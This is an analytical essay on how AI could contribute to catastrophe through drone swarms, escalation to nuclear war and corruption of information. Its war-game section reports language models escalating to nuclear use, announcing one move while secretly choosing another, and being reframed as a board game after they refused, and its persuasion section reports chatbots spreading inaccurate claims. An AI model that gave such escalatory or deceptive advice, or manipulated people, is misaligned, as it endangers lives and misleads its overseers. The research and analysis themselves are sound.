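1. Drones are expensive, so the price would have to fall below $10, and perhaps below $1.
2. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might arrive first and make drones irrelevant. It would have to come at least several years after small drones can navigate by themselves.
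3. Drones cannot fly far, so they would need a much longer range.
4. People can defend themselves, so the drones would have to get past defences and outnumber the targets those defences protect.
5. Nobody is likely to build a huge drone army and use it against civilians. This would take cheap manufacturing and an intense arms race or conflict, or else a cyberattack or a mistaken order.

In 2026 the price condition is far from met. The second condition may well hold, since nobody has built superintelligence and some small drones can already recognise targets. States are in a drone arms race, but no government is known to be building a force meant to kill civilians by the billion.

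Turchin put the chance of extinction through drone swarms at 1 per cent, but he gave no time period and did not derive the figure from his conditions. Five independent conditions with a 40 per cent chance each would give a combined chance of about 1 per cent. At 20 per cent each, the combined chance would be about one in 3,000, and the paper gives no reason to prefer either value. His estimate is for a chain of events that ends with an accidental command to attack all humans, not for a state killing everyone on purpose. He thought it much more likely that drones would be one of several causes of a collapse during a world war.

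### How many drones states can build

Maas and colleagues concluded in 2023 that swarms were unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near term, mainly because of limits on production. They cited a 2019 forecast by Janes, a defence information company, that the world would buy about 2,000 attack drones and 80,000 surveillance drones over the following decade. If half of the drones in an attack each killed one person, the attacker would need two million drones to kill a million people. Maas and colleagues noted that people bought about five million consumer drones in 2020, and that an attack on this scale could become possible if that whole industry switched to making weapons. They also doubted that states would want such a force when they already had more destructive weapons.

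Forecasts of drone production have been both too high and too low. Turchin relied on a prediction that consumers would buy 67 million drones in 2021, more than ten times the number they had bought the year before. The Janes forecast covered the larger military drones of its time, but not the small disposable ones that armies began to use in huge numbers after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

Ukrainian officials said the country made about 2.2 million drones in 2024 and planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025. President Putin said Russia made more than 1.5 million in 2024. These are wartime government claims and include drones that only carry cameras, but losses at the front suggest the order of magnitude is right. The US Army was buying only about 50,000 drones a year in late 2025, when its secretary, Daniel Driscoll, said he wanted at least a million within two or three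 years. China publishes no comparable figure for its military. Its companies make most of the world's consumer drones and many of the parts in Ukrainian and Russian ones, so China could probably build more drones than any other country.

Ukraine and Russia together made about 3.7 million drones in one year, nearly twice as many as Aguirre's assumptions would require for a million deaths. But each death in the war has probably taken far more drones than Aguirre assumes. The essay on drones as weapons of mass destruction attributes 80 per cent of the war's casualties to drones, though nobody can measure this share exactly. The British Ministry of Defence estimated that about 415,000 Russian soldiers were killed or wounded in 2025. If drones caused 80 per cent of these casualties and Ukraine used about four million drones that year, it used about 12 for each casualty. Most wounded soldiers survive,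 so it may have used around 40 for each death.

This is a crude estimate, and an attack on civilians might go differently. Many of Ukraine's drones looked for targets or hit vehicles, and the soldiers they attacked had trenches and jammers. Unprepared civilians would be easier to kill. Killing a million people might therefore take anywhere from two million drones, which is Aguirre's figure, to about 40 million. Large industrial countries could reach the lower end in about a year and perhaps the upper end after several years of war production, although Ukraine and Russia have been using up their drones almost as fast as they make them.

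The production limit that Maas and colleagues relied on has therefore become much weaker, at least for the countries with the most factories. Their doubts about motive still apply, and deaths along a single front would not be a global catastrophe by their definition. The limit remains just as strong for extinction, since making one drone for each person now alive would take more than 2,200 years at the combined Ukrainian and Russian rate of 2024.

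### How many drones choose their own targets

The figures from the front come mostly from drones flown by human pilots, so they do not yet show that killing can increase without soldiers. The best-known case of a drone that may have attacked people by itself comes from Libya. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts suggested that a Turkish-made drone, the Kargu-2, had attacked retreating fighters there in 2020 without a link to its operator. Common Dreams' *Humanity's Final Arms Race* (2021) reported that autonomous weapons "may have killed" human beings for the first time. But the panel did not confirm that anyone had died in such an attack or explain how it knew whether the drone was operating autonomously, and the manufacturer said that an operator has to approve each strike. Even if the account is right, it concerns individual drones, and nobody has shown that they worked as a swarm.

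Five years later the evidence was still thin. In November 2026 the television station WFTV carried an Associated Press report that cited activists who said drones capable of striking independently had been used in "some select instances", and added that there had been no widespread rollout. The activists want a ban and have no reason to play down the danger, which makes the limited claim more believable. But armies have little reason to reveal what their drones do without a pilot, and outsiders usually cannot tell from the wreckage.

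Fully autonomous weapons of other kinds have existed for longer. Maas and colleagues cite a 2017 survey that found 49 deployed systems able to select and engage targets without an operator. Few resemble the drones in the film. South Korea's sentry gun, for example, stands in the demilitarised zone on the border with North Korea and cannot move. Kallenborn argues that mobility greatly affects the risk to civilians, because they are unlikely to come near a gun fixed in an empty area.

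In Ukraine a pilot typically finds the target and steers towards it, and on some drones software takes over for the last part of the flight. This helps when jamming cuts the radio link, but a person still chooses the victim. According to *Drones* (2024), a post on DSHR's Blog, the war had not yet produced "slaughterbots", though it had made precision strikes between ten and a hundred times cheaper. Kallenborn calls the use of many drones that do not communicate with one another "drones en masse", which describes most of the drones in Ukraine. An army that fights this way still needs pilots in proportion to the number of drones it has in the air.

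Requiring a person to approve every attack also limits how large a swarm can grow. Kallenborn points out that an operator would have to follow reports from many sensors at once, and that extra operators would cancel the savings. Pilots of larger military drones already find the work hard. Kallenborn cites a 2017 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which about a third of the Air Force drone operators in a focus group showed signs of burnout. Armies that want very large swarms will therefore face pressure to give up human approval.

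Autonomous attacks have been rare, but this is only weak evidence that states could not carry them out. Russell and Scharre agreed years ago that the basic technology existed. An army in a normal war also needs drones that will not attack its own soldiers, and commanders may prefer a human pilot for that reason alone. A government that wanted to massacre a population far from its own forces could accept many more mistakes.

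No country, however, has demonstrated a swarm close to the size of the one in Aguirre's example. The United States tested 103 small unarmed drones that made decisions together, a test Kallenborn dates to January 2017. Israel used swarms to find and strike targets in Gaza in 2021, according to Maas and colleagues. A swarm of 200,000 would be almost 2,000 times the size of the American one. Kallenborn thinks the main difficulty is managing the flow of information among so many drones. An attacker could avoid part of this difficulty by dividing the drones into many small groups, but some drones would then be sent after people who were already dead.

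### How well defences work

Scharre told Breaking Defense that small drones are vulnerable to jamming, microwaves, other drones, nets and bullets, and said that even chicken wire could stop the drones in the film. Turchin replied that defences tend to cost more than attacks and to arrive later, and that only a small number of people can be protected well. Both may be right, since a net over a doorway is cheap but billions of people cannot stay behind nets for long.

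Evidence from real attacks is often hard to interpret. In January 2018, homemade drones attacked Russian bases in Syria. Kallenborn counts 13 drones and Turchin counts 31. Russia said it had stopped them all without injury. Turchin, citing a news report, puts the damage at millions of dollars. A group that claimed responsibility said it had destroyed an air-defence launcher worth about $400 million, but Kallenborn found no independent confirmation.

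The war in Ukraine provides better figures. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reported in early 2025 that between 60 and 80 per cent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets. The success rate was therefore 20 to 40 per cent at most, below the half that Aguirre assumed, and a drone that reaches its target does not always kill anyone. Jamming was one important cause of the failures. Both armies have since introduced drones that jammers cannot affect, and a drone that chooses its own target needs no radio link. Jamming, one of the defences on Scharre's list, will therefore lose much of its value as autonomy spreads.

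Defences against larger, long-range drones have done better. Ukraine's air force said it shot down or jammed 747 (92 per cent) of the 810 drones and decoys that Russia launched on one night in September 2025. At least four people died, far fewer than one for each drone that got through, partly because Russia was aiming mostly at buildings and industry and many residents were in shelters. If 8 per cent of drones got through and each of those killed one person, an attacker would need to launch 1.25 million drones to kill 100,000 people.

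Ukraine has had years to prepare, and few other countries could do as well on the first day of an attack. Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher writing for Lawfare, says protecting cities against small drones is an unsolved research problem. He points out that governments cannot put secret military equipment in every police car, and he wants them to pay for research early enough that factories can produce defences quickly when people need them. Aguirre's assumptions are therefore most plausible for a surprise attack on an unprepared city. They become less plausible with each later city, once people know to stay indoors and governments have begun to hand out nets and guns.

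Kallenborn thinks the same uncertainty makes swarms a poor strategic deterrent. A government that threatens to destroy its enemy wants to be sure that its weapon will work, and a swarm faces many possible defences that a nuclear missile does not. He has also argued that swarms could match the destruction of Hiroshima or Nagasaki but would probably fall short of most larger nuclear weapons. Maas and colleagues therefore expect armies to add swarms to their existing deterrents rather than replace them. The United States, Russia and China are among the countries best able to build millions of drones, and all three have nuclear weapons, so a drone war between any two of them could turn nuclear and kill far more people than drones alone could.

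## How a war fought with AI could escalate to nuclear war

Strategists classify escalation, such as from a drone war to a nuclear one, by what people intended. Escalation is deliberate when a government knowingly takes a more serious step because it expects to benefit. It is inadvertent when the other side sees an act as more serious than the government meant it to be. It is accidental when nobody in authority intended the act, for instance because a machine failed or a pilot got lost.

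The Cuban missile crisis came close to both kinds of unintended escalation on 27 October 1962. An American U-2 spy plane accidentally entered Soviet airspace after losing its way near the North Pole. In the Atlantic, American ships dropped small practice charges to signal a Soviet submarine to surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one crew member, the captain mistook the charges for an attack and considered firing the torpedo.

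Maas and colleagues add catalytic escalation, in which a third party sets off a nuclear war between two others by interfering with the systems that control their weapons. Whichever kind of escalation occurs, a person would nearly always still give the order to fire, perhaps falsely believing that their country was under attack.

### Flash war

Paul Scharre, the critic of *Slaughterbots*, popularised the term "flash war" for fighting that automated weapons start or widen faster than people can step in. He was drawing on the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another helped push the Dow Jones index down by about 9 per cent, before it recovered most of the loss within the hour. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too fast, but two armies at war have nobody above them who can halt the fighting.

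Suppose two rival navies keep armed autonomous drones in the same strait. One drone mistakes a sudden turn for an attack and fires. The other side's drones return fire, as instructed, and more join in from both sides. Within minutes both navies have lost ships and sailors in a battle that no commander ordered, even though every drone except the first may have worked as designed.

Automated weapons have already fired on the wrong targets. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries, which relied heavily on automation, shot down a British and an American aircraft and killed three airmen. The victims were on the same side, so nobody fired back. The flash war Scharre describes would require a similar error between enemies whose weapons are set to return fire. No flash war has happened, and large forces of such weapons are still some way off. Scharre told 80,000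 Hours that a shift to swarming warfare would probably come over the next several decades.

A flash war could not easily become nuclear at machine speed, because drones that can sink a ship cannot launch another force's nuclear missiles. The decision to use nuclear weapons would return to human leaders, who would have to make it with many people already dead, little idea of how the fighting began, and computer records that might show the enemy firing first. Because the machines had acted so quickly, the leaders would have missed the early stage of the crisis, when backing down is easiest.

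In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, the defence analyst P. W. Singer (2026) says that leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming strike and choose a response. He argues that hypersonic gliders, which use AI to manoeuvre around radars and defences, cut this to less than ten minutes. People under such pressure tend to settle on the first idea suggested. Singer points out that many of the most dangerous American proposals in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 came in its first days, and that Kennedy's advisers had time to drop them.

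Singer's estimate fits countries that depend on ground radar better than those with early-warning satellites, which can detect the heat of a launch but cannot show where a manoeuvring weapon will land. Hypersonic weapons also add to an existing danger of very short warning. Since the Cold War, a missile submarine close to an enemy's coast has been able to hit the capital in roughly ten minutes. AI is only one part of what makes hypersonic weapons work.

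Faster information could also help leaders avoid a war. *Algorithmic Stability*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, argues that most writing on AI and war dwells on risks such as flash wars and neglects the advantages AI could bring in bargaining. A government that understood its rival better might see sooner what deal was possible, but it might also see a good moment to attack.

### Threats to second-strike forces

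A second-strike force consists of nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate. As long as both sides have one, neither can expect to escape destruction by attacking first. States protect these weapons mostly by hiding them, in submarines at sea or on mobile missile launchers. Better sensors, and software that can search huge numbers of images, make the weapons harder to hide.

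Maas and colleagues give the example of cheap autonomous naval drones that follow nuclear-armed submarines. A government that believed it could find all of its enemy's weapons might be tempted to destroy them in a first strike, which would be deliberate escalation. The drones could also cause inadvertent escalation if their owner only wanted to watch the submarines but the other side took their presence as preparation for an attack.

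An attacker would need a near-perfect success rate against each launcher to have a good chance of destroying a large mobile arsenal. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and its enemy has a 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. On average five would survive, and if the chances are independent, the probability of destroying all 100 is only about 0.6 per cent. Even with a 99 per cent chance against each launcher, that probability is only 37 per cent. If the country had only ten launchers, a 95 per cent chance against each would give the attacker about a 60 per cent chance of destroying them all. Better tracking therefore threatens a small arsenal like North Korea's long before it threatens Russia's or America's.

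Fear of such a strike can do harm even if the strike would fail. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) quotes a RAND report as saying that a tracking system "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing". RAND's researchers thought a nearly effective system might be more dangerous than one that already worked. North Korea might respond by building more launchers, and Russia by building weapons that are harder to find. A frightened government might also let local commanders fire on their own authority, or plan to launch as soon as its sensors report an attack. Both would protect the weapons from a first strike but make it easier for a mistake to start a war.

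The clearest real case is Ukraine's attack on Russian bomber bases on 1 June 2025. Ukrainian agents had smuggled small drones into Russia in trucks and parked the trucks near several airfields, one of them more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. President Zelensky said the operation used 117 drones, each with its own pilot. Ukraine's security service said software could take over if a drone lost its signal. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials told reporters that about 20 were hit and around 10 destroyed. Most of the aircraft hit were bombers that could carry nuclear weapons.

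Ukraine had a conventional reason for the attack, because Russia was using the same bombers to fire cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities. But Russia's published nuclear policy, revised in November 2024, allows a nuclear response to attacks on facilities whose loss would disrupt its ability to retaliate. Ukraine had already risked such a response in May 2024, when its drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir. Russia could have treated either attack as a step towards disarming it.

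Russia answered with conventional missiles and drones, probably in part because its second-strike force was never in serious danger. The Federation of American Scientists estimated that bombers accounted for only about 200 of the roughly 1,700 strategic warheads Russia had deployed, with the rest on land-based missiles and submarines. Ukraine also had no nuclear weapons to follow up with, so Russia was under no pressure to fire its missiles before it lost them. An American attack on the same bombers would have looked much more threatening to Russia, because the United States could destroy many of the missiles too.

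The operation showed that cheap drones can reach aircraft parked deep inside a nuclear power, but not that they can disarm it. Small explosive charges cannot break open a missile silo, and the drones could not have reached a submarine on patrol. AI made little difference to the outcome, but a future attack using autonomous drones would need far fewer pilots and could strike many more bases at once.

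### Attacks that nobody can attribute

Deterrence depends on a state knowing whom to punish for an attack. For 17 days in December 2023, unidentified drones flew over Langley Air Force Base in Virginia, and nearly a year later American officials still could not say who had sent them. A drone that needs no radio link is even harder to trace, because investigators cannot follow a signal to its pilot.

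Computer attacks cause the same problem. Maas and colleagues note that governments may be slow to detect them and identify who is responsible. Some satellites and radars serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so an attack meant to disrupt only conventional operations could look like an attempt to blind the enemy before a nuclear strike. A third country could also exploit the confusion, much as Kallenborn and Ackerman imagined terrorists doing with a false-flag attack.

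False information adds to the risk of escalation. *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (Johnson, 2023) describes how false-flag cyber operations and deepfakes amplified Russian nuclear threats during the war in Ukraine. In January 2026, RAND advised the US military to look for ways to use AI in deception, according to Burdette (2026, MIT Security Studies Program). Singer reports that China has used war games to practise ways for AI systems to distort the enemy's picture of a battle. Such deception may win a battle, but an enemy who cannot tell what is happening is more likely to mistake a limited attack for the start of a nuclear one.

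Uncertainty can also make leaders more cautious. A government that does not know who attacked it risks retaliating against the wrong country, and one with a secure second-strike force can wait for better evidence. Strategists have worried since the 1950s about catalytic nuclear war, in which a third party provokes two countries into fighting, but none has occurred. An anonymous attack would be most dangerous if it seemed to threaten the victim's nuclear weapons, because the victim might lose them by waiting.

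### AI in early warning and targeting

Early-warning systems look for signs of an incoming nuclear attack. An article in War on the Rocks (2022) explained how machine learning could improve them, for example by helping drones to gather intelligence over long distances. If this made warnings more reliable, it would reduce the risk of war. Better software might have prevented the false alarm of September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles that did not exist. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be false.

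But a very accurate system can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million, and a system detects every attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. About 100 of every 101 alarms would be false. If false alarms were ten times rarer, there would still be ten for each real one. Petrov distrusted his equipment partly because it was new. An officer whose system had been right about everything else for years might be less likely to doubt it. Singer points out that there are no data from nuclear wars to train such a system on, so nobody can check it against real examples either.

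Armies use AI much more for finding conventional targets. Singer writes that American and Israeli forces used it in the 2026 war with Iran to track hundreds of thousands of moving objects, analyse possible targets and divide them among thousands of strikes. American forces hit more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, or about one every four minutes. Iran used AI to help track and target ships and American helicopters.

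Singer is writing commentary, not first-hand reporting, and he does not say how many of the 10,000 targets AI proposed, how often it was wrong or how long people spent checking each one. The number of strikes alone does not show how much the software contributed, because a large air force can hit thousands of targets without it. Human checks can become brief. In 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* quoted intelligence officers who said they had spent about 20 seconds checking each person that a program called Lavender picked out in Gaza. The Israeli military denied that it let software identify militants without proper review.

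Fast targeting of this kind could lead to nuclear war if the target list included something the enemy's nuclear forces relied on. An analyst with a few seconds to approve a strike on a radar may not notice that the same radar watches for nuclear missiles. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the war did not test this risk. Singer says nobody has linked the decision to go to war, or the use of AI in it, to the scenarios that worry most researchers.

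### Six ways AI could lead to nuclear war

Maas and colleagues describe six ways in which AI could raise the risk of nuclear war. They think AI combined with nuclear weapons is much more likely to cause a global catastrophe than autonomous weapons alone. The last column of the table shows whether each path needs a deliberate attack. This classification follows from their descriptions, but they do not sort the paths this way themselves.

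| Path | How it could lead to nuclear use | Does it need a deliberate attack? |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes nuclear decisions | A system that can order a launch or choose targets acts on a false alarm | No, but a government must choose to install it |
| People decide under pressure | Faster fighting, or an exaggerated idea of the enemy's AI, leads to a rushed order | No |
| AI runs supporting systems | A failure in a power grid, an intelligence network or the transport of warheads affects nuclear forces | No |
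| AI corrupts information | Leaders misread a crisis | Only if someone spreads falsehoods on purpose |
| AI helps hackers attack nuclear command systems | The attack disrupts control of the weapons, or the victim takes it for the start of a war | Yes, but the attacker may not want nuclear war |
| AI weakens strategic stability | One side thinks it can destroy the other's weapons, or fears losing its own | Yes for a planned first strike, but a misreading or malfunction could also start the war |

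Maas and colleagues found few states seriously interested in letting AI order a nuclear launch, though the Soviet Union had already automated part of the launch process with its Perimeter system. The other paths to nuclear war don't require a state to give AI that authority. A power company could install AI in its grid, or a navy could send drones to watch submarines, without either seeing a connection to nuclear weapons.

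The danger also varies by country. Maas and colleagues expect it to be greater where a government keeps its weapons ready for immediate use, connects new software to old equipment or has poor defences against hackers. Regular talks between rivals reduce the danger.

Most of the paths do not require anyone to want a nuclear war, and a government that did want one could start it without AI. The paths therefore give little support to the idea that a state would set out to destroy civilisation, and somewhat more to the idea that a state would attack for a smaller purpose and lose control of the escalation.

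### War games with language models

Armies may use language models to analyse information and suggest options, so researchers have tested how the models behave in simulated crises. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published an early experiment in 2024, and Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human experts the same year. Three more studies followed in 2026: Payne's *AI Arms and Influence*, Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, and *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues.

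| Study | Models | Size | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | 5 | 10 simulations per model in each of 3 scenarios | 27 actions, from talks to nuclear attack |
| Lamparth and colleagues | OpenAI models | Compared with 214 human experts playing in teams | Responses to a crisis between the US and China, none of them nuclear |
| Payne | 3 | 21 games, 329 turns | 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war |
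| Touchent | 9 | 30 runs for each model, scenario and language | A scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is a nuclear launch |
| Jensen and colleagues | 8 | About 380,000 responses to 151 scenarios | 5 options in a crisis, from no escalation to nuclear use |

Rivera and colleagues ran simulations in which one language model controlled eight imaginary countries as they dealt with one another over 14 turns. Most of the models they tested escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably. Some began arms races, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. The models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now several generations old, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

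Lamparth and colleagues found that the models and the human experts broadly agreed, but that the models "can be more aggressive" and that changes in the scenario affected them strongly. This is the only one of the five studies with human players, but it had no nuclear option, so it cannot show whether models are more willing than people to use nuclear weapons.

Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear superpowers. In each turn, both players announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The simulation sometimes randomly replaced an action with a more violent one, and only the player whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

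In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened a strategic strike on the enemy's homeland or went further. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and twice a random accident turned a lesser step by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and attacks. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when it was losing.

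GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne suggests that training made the model reluctant to escalate but did not rule escalation out, so the prospect of certain defeat could overcome its reluctance. He cannot test this without access to the training. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, which may explain some of the difference.

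Touchent gave each model a single decision to make as adviser to a country with nuclear weapons whose opponent had none. A nuclear launch guaranteed victory without retaliation. In one version the country was already certain to win, so a launch served no purpose. In English, GPT-5.2 and three other models still chose to launch in all 30 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 40 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. When Touchent asked the same question in Japanese, Claude Sonnet's rate fell to zero, but the models that nearly always launched in English still did.

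Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, ran the largest study. They asked the models every question five times and shuffled the order of the options. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of their answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models chose to threaten nuclear use more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States, perhaps partly because countries have different nuclear policies.

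The 95 per cent in Payne's study and the 2 per cent in Jensen and colleagues' measure different things. Payne counted the games that included nuclear use, and an average game had about 31 decisions by the two players. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of such games would include it. For 95 per cent of games to include it, the chance per decision would have to be about 9 per cent. The way of counting therefore explains much of the difference. The rest may come from the games, which put the players in severe crises and let each respond to the other's escalation.

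### What the war games cannot show

The results depend heavily on how researchers write the prompts. Touchent told the models that their leaders expected them to win, and did not mention civilians or ethics. Some models had refused to answer when he asked them directly about nuclear use, so he presented the choice as a move in a board game. Adding an instruction to reason in English raised Claude Sonnet's launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent in the version where the launch was pointless. A model whose answer changes this easily has no fixed willingness to use nuclear weapons for an experiment to measure.

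Models' answers also vary when only the order of the options changes. In Jensen and colleagues' study, all five runs gave the same answer for only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts, and for 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. This makes it hard to predict what a model would do in a real crisis, and is a good reason not to rely on its advice in one.

Nobody's life depends on a move in a simulation, and a model may treat the whole exercise as fiction. Human players in war games also know that nobody will die, and they sometimes use nuclear weapons too. A fair comparison would put people and models through the same game, but only models played in Payne's study. Even so, the *New York Post* reported the study under a headline that called the models more willing than humans to start a nuclear war, and Singer accepts this as accurate.

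The experiments also leave out the person who would make the decision. Singer argues that political leaders would neither hand a nuclear launch to a machine nor blindly follow its advice, because they have great confidence in their own judgement. He cites a study of more than 9,000 requests for AI projects that the Chinese military published, none of which involved nuclear decisions. The study is useful evidence about ordinary purchasing, but an army might keep a nuclear project secret. Most nuclear-armed states have also said that people will stay in control.

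A model could still influence a leader who does not intend to follow its advice. It might summarise the intelligence, list the options or estimate what the enemy will do next, and the leader might never learn that running it again would have produced a different list. None of the five studies measured how a model's advice changes what real decision-makers do, so whether this would make nuclear war more likely is unknown.

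### Why such a war may still be unlikely

In *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* (2025), Zachary Burdette and three colleagues at RAND consider how AI might start a war in the first place. According to a summary by RAND, they discuss six possibilities:

- AI gives a state such an advantage that its leaders see new opportunities for aggression.
- A state attacks to stop a rival from gaining an advantage of this kind.
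- AI makes war cheaper in lives and money, so leaders are quicker to start one.
- AI causes unrest at home, and leaders start a war abroad to distract people.
- An AI system takes military action by accident or because people lose control of it.
- AI tools give leaders wrong or overly aggressive advice.

Burdette and colleagues think that none of these is likely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders usually try to keep a crisis from getting worse, and nuclear weapons discourage aggression. Institutions, human oversight and arrangements for handling crises also help. These restraints have worked through earlier changes in military technology, which is a good reason to expect them to matter again.

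Their conclusion is about how wars begin, so it is less reassuring about a war already under way. Leaders who are losing a war have already failed to manage the crisis, and they may have lost some of their channels for talking to the enemy. The argument also relies on nuclear deterrence, which could weaken if states get better at tracking submarines and mobile launchers. The argument is strongest while second-strike forces remain secure, as the largest ones appear to be for now.

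Recent wars also give some comfort. Several conflicts with heavy use of drones have involved at least one state that has nuclear weapons or that most experts believe has them: Russia's war in Ukraine, Iran's exchanges of fire with Israel in 2024, the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, and the Iran war of 2026. No state has used nuclear weapons in any of them. Russia has refrained through more than four years of war in Ukraine, despite attacks on Moscow, an early-warning radar and its bomber force.

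Five conflicts are too few to show that the risk is small. If each had a one-in-ten chance of going nuclear, there would be a 59 per cent chance that none did. Only the fighting between India and Pakistan was between two nuclear-armed states. Each attacked the other's military bases with armed drones and missiles, and they agreed to a ceasefire after four days. Most of the drones had human operators or fixed targets, and neither country seriously threatened to destroy the other's nuclear arsenal.

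## How AI can be used to corrupt a society's information

Feldman, Dant and Foulds (2024) argue in *Killer Apps* that information can be a weapon, even though it cannot kill someone directly the way a drone can. The AI weapon they describe would do no physical damage, but would "exploit vulnerabilities in human psychology, social systems, and information networks". They expect people to stay in charge of it, because a weapon that ran by itself might manipulate the citizens and leaders of the country that built it.

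Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, use a broader definition. They count an AI system as weaponised if someone deliberately uses it to cause physical, digital or psychological harm or to gain an asymmetric advantage in a conflict, or if it could do these things immediately. Psychological harm includes propaganda and deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) on a scale meant to incite violence, disrupt civic processes or simulate official messages. The capability condition is very broad, since nearly every language model can write propaganda. Gupta and Reddie would exclude models with no credible route to misuse, but few models would qualify for that exclusion.

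A forged military order is a weapon under both definitions. Suppose a state imitates a general's voice to order a garrison to abandon its position. The state is exploiting the soldiers' trust in their commanders, and some of the soldiers may die within the hour.

It is less clear whether propaganda counts as an AI weapon. False stories about a stolen election can disrupt a civic process, so they meet Gupta and Reddie's definition. But Feldman and colleagues distinguish AI weapons from ordinary information operations, which spread stories that play on existing divisions. Their AI weapon would manipulate very many people in small, seemingly unimportant ways, so propaganda that AI only makes cheaper to produce might not qualify.

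Honest persuasion does not corrupt a society's information, even when a state uses it to win a war. Suppose a country at war uses a chatbot to tell enemy civilians, truthfully, how many of their soldiers have died. If this weakened the enemy's will to fight, Gupta and Reddie's definition would count the chatbot as a weapon, because neither definition requires the information to be false. But the chatbot would leave the civilians better informed.

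A state can corrupt information with AI in at least five ways, each with a different target:

- Persuasion in conversation targets one person's opinions.
- Fake personas that act together target people's sense of what everyone else thinks.
- Planted material targets the chatbots that people ask for facts.
- Forgery targets trust in a particular source, such as a newspaper or an army's commanders.
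- False claims of forgery target true evidence.

### Persuading individuals

The evidence is strongest for persuasion, because researchers can pay people to talk to a chatbot and measure their opinions before and after. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, averaging about nine minutes, with a model that tried to change their mind. The most persuasive version of GPT-4o moved opinions by almost 12 points compared with a control group. Conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

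The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Models told to provide facts and evidence were 27 per cent more persuasive than models simply told to be persuasive. Fact-checking software rated 81 per cent of the models' claims as accurate, but accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. In the most persuasive combinations of model and method, about 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. Telling a model to make up its facts did not make it significantly more persuasive, which suggests that a state has no clear advantage in using false claims where true ones would also serve its purpose.

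In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, extra training made AI more persuasive, and with it a small open model matched one version of GPT-4o. A state therefore would not need the most advanced model, or permission from the company that owns it. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to had a smaller effect, of under one point. Many people nevertheless fear that AI will tailor its arguments to each victim. According to Detector Media, an article in *Foreign Affairs* reported that the Chinese company GoLaxy had used AI to build profiles of hundreds of American lawmakers and public figures. GoLaxy has denied doing this kind of profiling.

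A chatbot could also persuade people better than the skilled humans a state might otherwise hire. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set AI against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. Two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place did not significantly improve the debaters' results.

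The AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants who heard more inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied. A state could therefore use invented facts to make up for a weak case.

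These changes of opinion fade. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found that a chatbot was about as persuasive as a video of a human advocate. They asked participants for their opinions again five weeks later. The table compares their result with those of the other two studies.

| Study | Time since the conversation | Share of AI's effect on opinions that remained |
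|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Chen and colleagues | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026 | 5–10 months | 14% |

In the last study, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable.

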